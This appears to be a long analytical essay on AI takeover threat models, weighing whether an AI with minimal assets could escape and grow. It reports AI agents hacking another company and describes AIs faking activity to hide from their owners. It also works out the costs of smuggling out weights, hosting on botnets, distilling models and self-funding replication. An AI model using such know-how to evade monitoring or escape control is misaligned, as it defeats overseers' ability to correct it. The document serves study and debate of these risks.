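The claim that extra assets cannot hurt holds for assets the AI can abandon, such as coins in a wallet or a server rented under a false name, because a rich AI could ignore them and follow the poor AI's plan. It fails for hardware in a company's data centre, because ignoring the hardware would not free the AI from the company. The company can read the model's written reasoning, limit what it connects to, retrain it or switch it off. An AI with a few hacked machines and no owner might therefore have more freedom than one with a vast cluster and a security team watching it.

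Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes how a company could strengthen that supervision. Cheap, fast language models could continuously check a more capable system's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. This would make it harder for the system to plot while its users were asking it for help. Kraus also treats the obstacles Sable gets past as things people could improve. Researchers could stop when a model begins to reason in a language their tools cannot interpret. Companies could guard their weights better, and biological laboratories could tighten their security.

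How much supervision hinders an AI depends on how well the owner does it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on its own research infrastructure broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to find out, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. It then began stopping the runs and quarantined the main model's weights, as it describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI could still stop the models because they were running on its computers, but it could not have stopped a copy on a stranger's server.

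Karnofsky describes how an AI could keep using a company's assets while escaping its supervision. AIs working for the company might find security holes in its servers and use them to fake their own activity. The company would see them working hard on profitable projects while they used its server farm as their headquarters. An AI that managed this would be better off than one with no assets. So the claim that more assets never hurt an AI is probably true only if the company is careless.

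### What follows if the lone AI would fail

The argument depends on the claim that an AI could win from nothing, because the other two premises only extend that result to real systems. If the claim is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true, just as someone who cannot lift 100 kilograms may still be able to lift 50. A reader who thinks the mail-order protein plan would never work therefore has good reason to reject the a fortiori argument, but not to conclude that an AI with a company's hardware and customers would be harmless.

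This mistake is easy to make because people remember the story. An AI with nothing but an email account looks like an underdog, and readers may think they have dealt with the danger once they think of a way to beat it. So the less writers give the AI, the more its success would prove, but the fewer readers will believe the story.

The first premise, that the AI starts with "only its own intelligence", also gives it more than it appears to, because the writer decides how much intelligence that is and can make the AI cleverer if a step looks too hard. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky gave the humans half a billion years to plan a three-day escape. That much thinking time is probably a bigger advantage than money or a robot army, though giving them either of those would have looked like cheating.

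A little notation shows what a story can establish. Let $T(a, r, w)$ mean that an AI with ability $a$ and resources $r$ could take over a world $w$. A completely convincing story about a minimal-asset start would establish

$$T(a_0, r_0, w_0),$$

where $a_0$ is the ability the writer chose, $r_0$ is almost nothing, and $w_0$ is the world of the story, with its obliging laboratories and inattentive owners. To apply this to a real system, we need $r \geq r_0$, which is nearly always true. But we also need $a \geq a_0$, and the real world must resist at least as weakly as the fictional one. A real system could have a thousand times the hardware and still fail on either of these.

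Collier made a similar point in a comment on LessWrong. Harms had defined the "it" in the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Collier replied that such a system is capable of takeover by definition, and that the open question is whether every misaligned superintelligence would be. She thinks AIs across a wide range of ability would outperform human experts but still be unable to take over by themselves. What happened in that range would depend largely on how people responded, including people with AIs of their own. She therefore calls takeover a "two-place function", meaning that no level of intelligence guarantees it in all circumstances.

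One reply is that people underestimate what intelligence can do. The online post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* describes surprising feats by exceptionally able people and argues that an AI could do even more surprising things. A reader commented that a person with one extreme skill is already at the edge of what is normal, and that a system with all of those skills, running as many copies or at many times human speed, would be far beyond it.

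This makes the ability in the stories easier to believe. The AI would need to match the best human at each task, rather than think a million times faster than us, and we know that each of those levels is possible. It is less clear that such an AI could start from nothing, because the people who performed the feats had bodies, legal identities and usually somebody to feed them when they were young.

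### The quarrel over the 2025 book

More broadly, Collier, who is herself worried about superintelligent AI, argues that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on premises it does not defend. She says the book assumes that the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI, that no other system will be able to monitor or counter it, and that its ability to improve its own code will make its hardware largely irrelevant. Stories in which an AI starts with almost nothing need similar premises. A lone program with little compute is much less likely to succeed if rivals of similar ability are looking for it, or if it cannot become more capable without buying more chips.

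She also objects that the book gives only two sentences to fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump from below human level to far above it on most intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but she writes that they have spent plenty of time there.

Collier calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Her example is the book's argument that AIs will have strange values because companies grow them through training instead of writing them by hand. In 2006, Yudkowsky expected people to write AIs by hand but reached the same conclusion, arguing that an AI's values would change abruptly as it improved itself. If self-improvement is the real reason, she argues, it does not matter how people build the earlier, weaker systems.

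Yudkowsky answered that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. Harms compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid heading for Earth, where decades of experience with spacecraft might help but we would still get only one attempt. Slow progress would let people practice on AIs too weak to take over, which is not the same as practicing on one that could. A reader commenting on *More Was Possible* pointed out that Sable puts off an intelligence explosion because it cannot yet improve itself safely.

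Collier then conceded that she had carelessly treated an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a sharp discontinuity as much the same thing. She still made the narrower claim that the story needs some radical break between Sable and earlier AIs, because Sable gains the ability and the desire to escape overnight. Another LessWrong user objected that the difference is only one of degree. In the book, models had been thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024, and Sable is the first that is clever enough to succeed. Collier replied that in that case Galvanic should have been able to use what people learned from the earlier models to contain Sable.

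This criticism of the story seems fair. If progress is gradual, the first AI able to take over will face a world that has already dealt with many weaker AIs that stole, copied themselves or ran scams, rather than the world of 2025, and some defenders will have improved as a result. Kraus similarly finds it implausible that, in a world with AIs as capable as Sable, nobody ever suspects that an autonomous AI might be responsible for a plague that lasts for years. But Harms is right that if any AI is ever strong enough to win, there must be a first one, and people could not correct a mistake with it afterwards. Gradual progress improves their chances of avoiding that mistake.

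Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a harsher criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize. They begin by noting that their work, according to critics, will destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about the AIs we have now, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. In their view, a theory that predicts only what future superintelligences will do is unfalsifiable in practice.

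Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's book explains away the existing evidence. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations the AIs never encountered in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI trained to sound friendly would do so whatever its goals were. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody takes that seriously without specific evidence. They compare the book's method to theology because both involve reasoning at length about extremely powerful beings that nobody can observe.

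Most of the essay is about what AIs would want, but Barnett and colleagues also describe a continuum of power, from an agent that can do nothing to one that can easily take over the world. Microsoft is in the middle, because it would be hard to shut down but could not conquer humanity. They expect AIs to pass through the middle too, where people could observe problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared AIs to dragons that behave well until they are fully grown and then roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues respond that, since dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether one that grew up slowly would be easier to tame.

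S.K., an online commenter, objected to the essay's evidence from how current models behave. S.K. argued that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying, and we would expect good behaviour whether or not its goals were friendly. Another reader added that some risks may appear only in very capable systems, so people have to reason about them before they can observe them. The same reader complained that when researchers do produce a dangerous behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

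S.K.'s reply explains why good behaviour today is weak evidence, but it also means that the theory makes no prediction about today's behaviour, which was Barnett and colleagues' complaint. The theory does predict that some later models will start to misbehave as they become able to get away with it. It would count against the theory if capable systems consistently declined many safe chances to escape, but only if researchers were sure that the systems did not recognise those chances as tests.

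The charge fits some parts of the takeover stories better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly every path to end the same way, so a critic who shows that Sable's path, or any other single path, would fail has not refuted them. They may be right, but if their claim would stand even after every example failed, it needs some other kind of evidence. The individual steps of starting with few assets are easier to test. Researchers can measure whether an agent can copy itself, earn more than it spends, or persuade a stranger to run an errand. Those results apply only to the systems tested, so repeated failures would not show what a much more capable AI could do.

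### Hundreds of millions of human-level workers

Karnofsky's argument is about an AI that does remote work at roughly human level. It doesn't require the AI to be a lone genius or to start from nothing. To estimate how many copies the AI's builder could run, he uses figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which bases its estimates of the computing an AI would need on the human brain.

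The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Karnofsky assumes that training the AI takes about $10^{30}$ FLOP and that running one copy takes about $10^{14}$ FLOP per second. Computers that could train the system could therefore run it for

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}.$$

This is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

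The result depends directly on the two assumptions. If running a copy took ten times as much compute, there would be 30 million copies, still more than the number of people any company employs. The developer must also still have use of the computers after training. A company that had rented them and spent its whole budget would have to raise about the same sum again, though investors would presumably be eager to fund a system that could do any remote worker's job.

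From there the population could grow without anyone hacking or stealing. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could research how to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky supposes that many of them would be as skilled as highly paid scientists, software engineers and financial traders. He thinks they could plausibly build a virtual economy at least as big as the human one, though he does not claim to know how fast they would invent things or make money.

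He imagines a comparably large population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation through the internet. We would worry about them even though they could not touch anything on Earth. These attackers also start from an internet connection, but their advantage is their number rather than their genius. Even S.K., who defends Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks that one superintelligent human could not wipe out humanity and rebuild civilisation, and that a group of such people would have to work together closely.

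Karnofsky's scenario is closer to how companies use AI now than the protein story is. Companies already run many copies of a model at once, so he doesn't have to explain how the AI gets its first computer. But the copies do have to be roughly as capable as skilled people across the whole range of remote work. They also have to turn against humans together, which Karnofsky assumes in order to ask who would win. Finally, they have to find somewhere to run that humans cannot shut down, since several hundred million copies in a few data centres are easy to switch off. For this, he relies on human allies and on fooling the company that owns the servers.

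He also considers a world in which cautious people let human-level AIs use only a tiny part of the available compute. A single AI could then hack enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and start earning money to rent more machines. The researcher Carl Shulman describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". This AI also starts with minimal assets, but it has roughly human ability. The danger is that people's caution would leave a lot of hardware idle, and the AI could buy or steal access to it.

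Kraus points out the opposite difficulty in the world with many AIs. By the time a superintelligence appears, there could be billions of highly competent AI agents, and many of them might be working for people who do not want any single agent to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the agents to side with one another, because nobody will know how to control their goals. Kraus thinks the agents might be easier to control than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and that even imperfect control might be enough to stop most of them from colluding.

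## From small seed programs to large trained models

Early writers could ignore the cost of hardware partly because they expected the AI to be small. They imagined a few people writing a program that would run on ordinary computers, improve its own code, and spread over the internet when it needed more machines. Companies now train their most capable AIs instead of writing them by hand, and the resulting weights are very large and run well only on GPUs. To move itself, such an AI would have to copy much more data than the early writers imagined, and it could run on far fewer machines.

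### A program that rewrites itself

In an archived email, *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) required a seed AI to understand its own source code as well as rewrite it. Rewriting without understanding achieves little. For example, programmers can run an optimising compiler, which makes other programs faster, on its own code. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed out that the compiler gains speed once, perhaps 50 percent, and then never improves again. He thought Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. It changed some of its own rules of thumb, used the new rules to make a few more changes, and then stopped making progress.

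Yudkowsky expected a newly built AI to stall in the same way. Its programmers would have to keep improving it until its own improvements were large enough to lead to others. So even a seed AI would start with an unlisted asset, the work people put in before it could improve itself. After that, he thought it would have a natural advantage at programming, because code would be its native environment. He compared a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex, who has to paint pixel by pixel.

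Yudkowsky suspected that a mind about as formidable as a human one would fit on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996. He thought that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly, and that the brain must waste a lot of effort making up for the slowness of its neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. He said this was a rough guess with no real numbers behind it.

Yudkowsky also described how such a program might spread, which he called "eating the Internet". In his example, an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It reads the machine code of operating systems and routers, finds flaws, and takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five. Every later improvement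 would also run on the added computers.

One forum commenter of the period tried to put numbers on it. Some *botnets*, networks of other people's computers that one operator has infected and controls remotely, had about 350,000 members. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their home computers and games consoles to science, had 290,000 active machines that together performed about $10^{15}$ operations per second. The commenter supposed that AI would arrive in twenty years, that home computers would by then be a hundred times faster, and that the AI would need at least $10^{13}$ operations per second. A botnet of the same size could then support

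$$\frac{10^{15} \times \frac{350{,}000}{290{,}000} \times 100}{10^{13}} \approx 12{,}000$$

copies of the AI, or one AI with 12,000 times the computing power. This calculation treats a botnet as one big computer. Folding@home could come close to that because its work divides into pieces that separate machines can finish on their own. Whether a mind divides as neatly depends on how people build it.

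### Design insight or learned content

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what a capable AI would consist of. Lenat had concluded from his program Eurisko that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He then led Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand so that the system would eventually know enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible. He argued that if lack of knowledge was the main obstacle, nobody should expect a clever new design to produce a sudden leap.

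Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in it with a random label and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well after this change, he argued, but Cyc would have little left beyond counting and some simple logic. He said he would not fear Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of the Moon. Hanson replied that conversation is action too, and that the same swap would destroy a person's ability to converse.

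Hanson later compared minds to cities. Land in and around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, because people want to be near the other people there. Anyone who could create the same attraction on another fifty-mile square would make a fortune, yet nobody worries that a genius will discover a theory of cities and use it to take over the world. Cities work well because people have got many details right, and Hanson thought that minds improve in the same gradual way.

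Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness and letting it find the next, would multiply that effectiveness by $2^{20}$, or about a million. But he saw no sign of such a series in AI research, where people kept rearranging a few old ideas in systems with too little content. Yudkowsky cited human babies as a good design that learns from raw experience. Hanson answered that babies inherit a lot of content in their genes and that adults teach them much of the rest.

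An AI that starts with few assets could take over much more easily if Yudkowsky was right that intelligence comes mainly from good design rather than learned content. A good design can be short, so an AI could copy it in moments and improve it by thinking. Learned content takes up storage, and acquiring more of it requires data and the hardware to process it.

### What trained models settled

Large language models, the AIs behind today's chatbots and agents, show that Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. They need an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected. But a fairly simple design learns that content from raw text, without people typing it in, which is closer to Yudkowsky's babies than to Cyc.

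A language model is a poor fit for the idea of a seed AI. According to an early version of LessWrong's seed AI entry, neural networks, which include language models, might have much more difficulty improving themselves. A language model's abilities are in its weights, billions of learned numbers that a programmer cannot read and edit like source code. The model could write a better version of the program that trained it, but it would be no cleverer until somebody ran that program on a great deal of hardware.

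In 2008 Yudkowsky described a similar scenario, which he thought less likely than his main one. Programmers who only partly understood their work would build a mind that was good at many tasks but bad at modifying itself. It might already use huge amounts of hardware, and they would push it smoothly up to average human ability. He said this outcome would count against him to some degree. He ruled out the stronger possibility that programmers could keep pushing such a mind past the level of a very smart human without it learning to redesign itself and taking off. That prediction is still open. AI companies increasingly use AI for their own coding and research, but as of 2026 they still need people for it.

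The success of large models also hasn't shown that a small one can't succeed. One online commenter argued that scale must matter most, since several quite different designs match the standard one without clearly beating it. Another replied that these designs might all share the same limitation.

### Moving a trillion parameters

Each learned number in a model is a *parameter*. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. To run at a useful speed, the model normally has to fit entirely in GPU memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200s, high-end data-centre GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each, has about 1.1 terabytes, so the model nearly fills it. Newer GPUs have more memory, but the AI still has to find or pay for a machine of this class.

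The model also has to be copied to the machine that will run it. The table shows how long files of different sizes take to send over a fast connection (one gigabit per second) and a home connection (20 megabits per second upload). The first row, human DNA, is for comparison. It holds about 750 megabytes, which shows how small the instructions for building a mind that learns can be.

| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 20 megabits per second |
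|---|---|---|---|
| Human DNA | 750 megabytes | 6 seconds | 5 minutes |
| A trillion parameters at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 4.6 days |
| Sable's weights | 8 terabytes | 18 hours | 37 days |
| Clippy's weights | 50 terabytes | 4.6 days | 231 days |

The 18 hours for Sable come from dividing eight terabytes, or 64 trillion bits, by a billion bits per second, which gives 64,000 seconds. Its developer would have most of a day to notice the traffic. Sable could send the file at a tenth of the speed to be less conspicuous, but then the copying would take more than a week. Clippy has less time, since in Gwern's story it has escaped and made its first fortune within a day or so. To move 50 terabytes in one hour, it would need a connection of about 111 gigabits per second at both ends. Large data centres have such connections, but the owner of a neglected cloud machine would probably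 notice the bill for the traffic.

### Why a botnet is a poor host

The AI could use the memory of a million infected home computers without paying for it. If each computer could spare eight gigabytes, 125 of them could hold the one-terabyte model, so the botnet could in theory run 8,000 copies, not far from the forum commenter's 12,000.

The connections between the computers would make the model slow. To produce each token, the data has to pass through all 125 computers in turn. If every hop over the internet takes 40 milliseconds, one token takes five seconds and a 500-word page takes almost an hour, which is slower than most people write by hand. Each group of 125 computers could work on many pages at once, so the botnet's total output would be much higher, but that would not help an agent that has to see the result of one action before it chooses the next.

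Home computers also go offline without warning. If each has a 99 percent chance of staying online for the next hour, the chance that all 125 stay online is $0.99^{125}$, or about 28 percent. The AI could keep spare copies of every piece, but then it would have fewer copies of the model.

None of this applies to a model small enough to fit on one home computer. A million such computers could run up to a million complete copies, which would need to exchange only occasional messages. A botnet's usefulness therefore depends mostly on how small a capable model can get.

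### Why large models are getting easier to host

Developers of some capable models, called *open-weight* models, publish the weights for anyone to download. In January 2026, for instance, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. An AI built on such a model would not have to smuggle out its weights, and no company could delete every copy. But if an AI with secret weights escaped by switching to a public model, it would lose any abilities that the public model lacked, and perhaps its goals too.

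Models have also become cheaper to run. Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic to roughly a thirtieth. The other parameters still have to be in memory, but if the user accepts a slower model, they can be kept in ordinary server memory, which costs less than GPU memory. Developers can also halve the size of the file by storing each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of accuracy.

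A further method is *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. A distilled model with 30 billion parameters at half a byte each takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The small model usually knows fewer facts than the large one and does worse on hard problems. An AI that distilled itself before escaping could therefore run in many more places, but it would be less capable, and it would first need the hardware to do the distilling.

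Training a model over ordinary internet connections is harder than running one over them, because the machines have to keep exchanging updates about as large as the model. For a model with ten billion parameters at two bytes each, one update takes more than two hours to upload over a home connection, and ordinary training involves many thousands of them. Newer methods let each machine work alone for longer and compress what it sends. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used these methods to train a model of that size on servers spread over three continents. But each server had eight data-centre GPUs, so the experiment is better evidence about scattered data centres than about infected laptops.

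### A brain in a box in a basement

Some researchers don't expect large models to lead to superintelligence. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how an AI that worked like a brain might behave, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never become superintelligent but a different kind of AI will. That AI could be small enough to fit the old picture of a "brain in a box in a basement".

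Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million units with much the same structure, and he thinks they all run roughly the same learning algorithm. The instructions for the whole brain fit in a small genome. With that one design, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that researchers have not yet found.

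Byrnes argued that the missing algorithm could have gone undiscovered despite the money at stake, because ideas that look simple afterwards can take a long time to find. His examples included wheeled suitcases, which nobody made for years although anyone could have, and the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. He also considered whether language models might find the algorithm themselves, but expected them to remain only useful tools in the search.

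Byrnes had estimated the hardware earlier, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He estimates that $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ signals per second cross the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. He allows one arithmetic operation per signal, so $10^{14}$ operations per second should be enough. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming GPU that went on sale in 2022, performs about $8.3 \times 10^{13}$. He thinks the real requirement is much lower, because a program can use the brain's method without simulating its neurons. Similarly, one programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer to reproduce a 1990 games console exactly, while 25-megahertz PCs had run good imitations in the 1990s.

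The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but Byrnes argues that it stores no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the same gaming GPU's memory. He gave a 75 percent chance that, after people had spent a few years improving the algorithm, a single gaming PC from January 2023 could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann.

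In 2025 Byrnes went further and guessed that a single gaming GPU would also be enough to train such an AI from scratch, in perhaps a couple of weeks. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups worldwide could use the method once it was known, and monitoring giant data centres would reveal little. He also expects very little warning. He thinks it might take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from the new kind of AI's first impressive results to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast that assumes something closer to today's methods, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

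Byrnes's reason is that language models reach roughly human ability quickly by copying what people have written, while the AI he describes would have to work everything out for itself, like AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Whatever stopped such an AI from becoming superintelligent would probably also stop it from reaching human level, so by the time it was useful, most of the work of making it superintelligent would be done.

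If Byrnes is right, most of the arithmetic about large models would not apply. The AI's weights would copy in 100 seconds at a gigabit per second. A botnet of gaming PCs would suit it very well, because each machine could run a complete copy. The AI would still need internet access and someone to build it, but a small group could build it without a large budget.

### Objections to Byrnes

Ryan, a commenter in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, accepts that the final algorithm might be small but doubts that people would find the efficient version first. Early versions might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain, but they would already be useful, so companies with large clusters would run them. Companies could also combine them with language models, which would smooth the transition. Ryan expects that, more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming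 GPU, somebody with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The core of today's language models is simple enough to explain in a guide of about 30 pages, yet researchers took many years to develop it.

Ryan and Byrnes also disagree about what AlphaZero shows. Ryan notes that its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, while the total computing it had used grew less than threefold. Despite that fast rise, Ryan estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing if developers adapted the program properly at each scale. Earlier programs that relied on human games and rules of thumb had also come fairly close to human level. Byrnes replied that language models are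 like those earlier programs and that the new AI he expects is like AlphaGo. Ryan answered that, if so, language models will do a large share of human work first, and the new AI will arrive on vast hardware.

Another commenter argued that because evolution can only add one useful change at a time, the brain must have grown out of many small innovations, so people should expect to see partial versions of it working. A reply compared the brain to a modern steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

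A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* objected that Byrnes's hardware estimate compares two different kinds of operation, because only a few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, whereas GPUs are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI able to match humans would need $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second five years after its first demonstration, or about 3,600 gaming GPUs. Byrnes thinks this is several thousand times too high, perhaps because the forecasters had a less demanding kind of AI in mind and assumed no important new algorithms.

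The brain shows that a small physical system can think as well as a person, but not that a gaming GPU can, or that the cheap version will come before the expensive one. For an AI that starts with minimal assets, that order matters more than how little hardware such systems eventually need. If the expensive version comes first, the first dangerous AI will belong to an organisation with a data centre, and other people will be using similar systems by the time one can run in a basement. Byrnes's best reply is that researchers do far more experiments on small clusters than on the largest ones, and a university group that found the algorithm might improve it on the hardware it had.

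### Does self-improvement need a large training run?

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first human-made self-sustaining reaction, in Chicago in 1942, that number was 1.0006. The reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If it had reached 1.0006 without the late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In Yudkowsky's fast scenario, the AI has no such delay. It rewrites its software, or buys or steals much more hardware, and uses each gain at once without waiting for anybody to build a chip factory.

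If each improvement requires a new training run, the AI has to wait and pay for each run. The time and money needed depend on what it is trying to change. An agent can write itself better tools, instructions and notes at almost no cost, without changing its weights. It can also fine-tune its weights, which means training them a little more. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a billion tokens, that is $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or about a week on one data-centre GPU performing $10^{15}$ operations per second at full efficiency.

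Memory limits used to rule out training very large models on a single GPU, but that seems to be changing. Gwern's *'AI hardware' directory* lists a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues, *MegaTrain*, on training models of more than 100 billion parameters on one GPU at full precision. An escaped AI with one good server and suitable data might therefore be able to train itself to specialise in, for example, hacking. Training the same model from scratch on a trillion tokens would take that GPU about 19 years.

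Training a new model that beat the best existing ones would take far more computation. Ryan's example of a large run of imitation training uses $10^{26}$ operations. Another commenter estimated in 2025 that $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000. The commenter expected that price to fall to $30,000 within five years. At the 2025 price, Ryan's run would cost about $67 million, and the $10^{30}$ operations Karnofsky assumed for a human-level AI would cost nearly $700 billion.

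A lone AI could try to reduce these sums by inventing better algorithms. Byrnes quotes an older OpenAI estimate, taken from an online discussion, that algorithms became 44 times more efficient over seven years. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* expected software alone to yield a factor of 10 to 1,000 before progress had to wait for slow and expensive changes in hardware. The commenter worried about a roughly hundredfold gain over 6 to 12 months, much slower than the ten-thousandfold gain within days in some early stories. A hundredfold gain would still cut the $67 million to about $670,000, which a successful thief could afford.

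But the AI has to find the better algorithm first, and researchers test new training methods by training models with them. An AI with one server can run only small tests, and some methods that work at a small scale fail at a larger one. In what Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI with a fixed amount of hardware soon stops improving. Byrnes does not expect the kind of AI he describes to face that problem. In a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he argued that the story of long-running efficiency gains in language models is partly misleading, and that the true part comes from those models' dependence on data and computing power.

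An AI like today's models would lose most of its means of improvement if it escaped. Inside the company, it can propose a training method, and the company will pay to test it on thousands of GPUs. Sable, for example, gets Galvanic's next training run to strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep. Outside, the AI can fine-tune itself and write better tools, but it cannot train a stronger successor until it finds tens of millions of dollars or a much cheaper method.

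## Earning money and paying for computers

Before an escaped AI could save tens of millions of dollars to train a stronger successor, it would have to pay for the server it runs on. Without a sponsor, it would need to do paid work for customers, spend part of the income on the server, and save the rest until it could rent a second server and start a copy there. The copy would then do the same.

Suppose the agent earns $R$ dollars an hour and spends $C$ dollars an hour to keep running, and that setting up a copy costs $K$ dollars. $K$ covers prepaid rent on the new server, moving the weights, and any attempts that fail. The agent saves $R - C$ every hour, so it can fund a copy after

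$$T = \frac{K}{R - C}\ \text{hours}.$$

Suppose an AI agent earns $25 an hour, spends $20 and needs $1,200 to copy itself. It saves $5 an hour, so it can make a copy after 240 hours, or ten days. If no one interferes, one agent becomes two after ten days, four after twenty and about a thousand after a hundred. But if income falls by 10 percent, to $22.50, the wait doubles, and if it falls by 20 percent, the agent saves nothing and can never make a copy.

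Hosting companies and the police will also shut some copies down. If the copies share one wallet, a copy's savings outlive it, and the population shrinks whenever copies last less than about ten days on average. At an average of five days, for example, each generation is half as large as the one before. Copies that last 20 days on average each pay for two successors. If each copy instead keeps its own wallet and loses the money when it is shut down, the population avoids shrinking only if each copy has at least an even chance of surviving its first ten days. If the risk of shutdown is constant, that means an average life of at least about 14 days.

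Qu and colleagues express this condition as a race between new copies and takedowns, and calculate the copying speed from the agent's finances. The condition leaves out the first server, which someone has to provide before the agent can earn anything.

### What a server costs

A server with eight H100s, data-centre GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2022, has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide on the blog of the computing marketplace Akash, lists prices of about $2 to $12 an hour for one H100, with a market median near $3.39. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists an eight-GPU Amazon server at $47.76 an hour, or $5.97 per GPU. The table applies these prices to an agent that earns $25 an hour and needs $1,200 for a copy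 of itself.

| Price of one H100 per hour | Eight H100s per hour | Left over from $25 | Time to fund a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (low end) | $16.00 | $9.00 | 5.6 days |
| $2.73 (Akash's own offer) | $21.84 | $3.16 | 16 days |
| $3.39 (median) | $27.12 | −$2.12 | Never |
| $5.97 (Amazon) | $47.76 | −$22.76 | Never |

A customer who shops around can pay $20 an hour, but at the median price the agent in the example goes broke. It would have to earn about $238,000 a year to break even on that server. However, one server can work on many tasks at once, so if the agent ran thirty workers side by side, each would need to earn about 90 cents an hour.

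Rents for the best hardware have risen. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı found that the median price of the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for GPUs from 2020 to 2023, which include the H100 and several cheaper chips, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and GPUs from before 2020 became cheaper. SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that H100 rents rose 40 percent in 2026, and attributed this to soaring demand for AI models, including open-weight ones.

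A smaller model costs much less to host. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* includes a 27-billion-parameter model that runs on a single older GPU, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour according to the paper. An agent could also avoid renting GPUs by paying to use a company's model over the internet. Qu and colleagues cite one such model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. But the agent then wouldn't possess its own weights, and the company could close its account.

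### Designs for agents that pay their own way

In the *Self-Sovereign Agent* paper, Qu and colleagues design such a loop around a cryptocurrency wallet, where the agent keeps a reserve for bad weeks. They add another loop to keep the business running as conditions change. The agent tracks its profits, failures and bans, proposes and tests changes to its own methods, and reverses any that make results worse.

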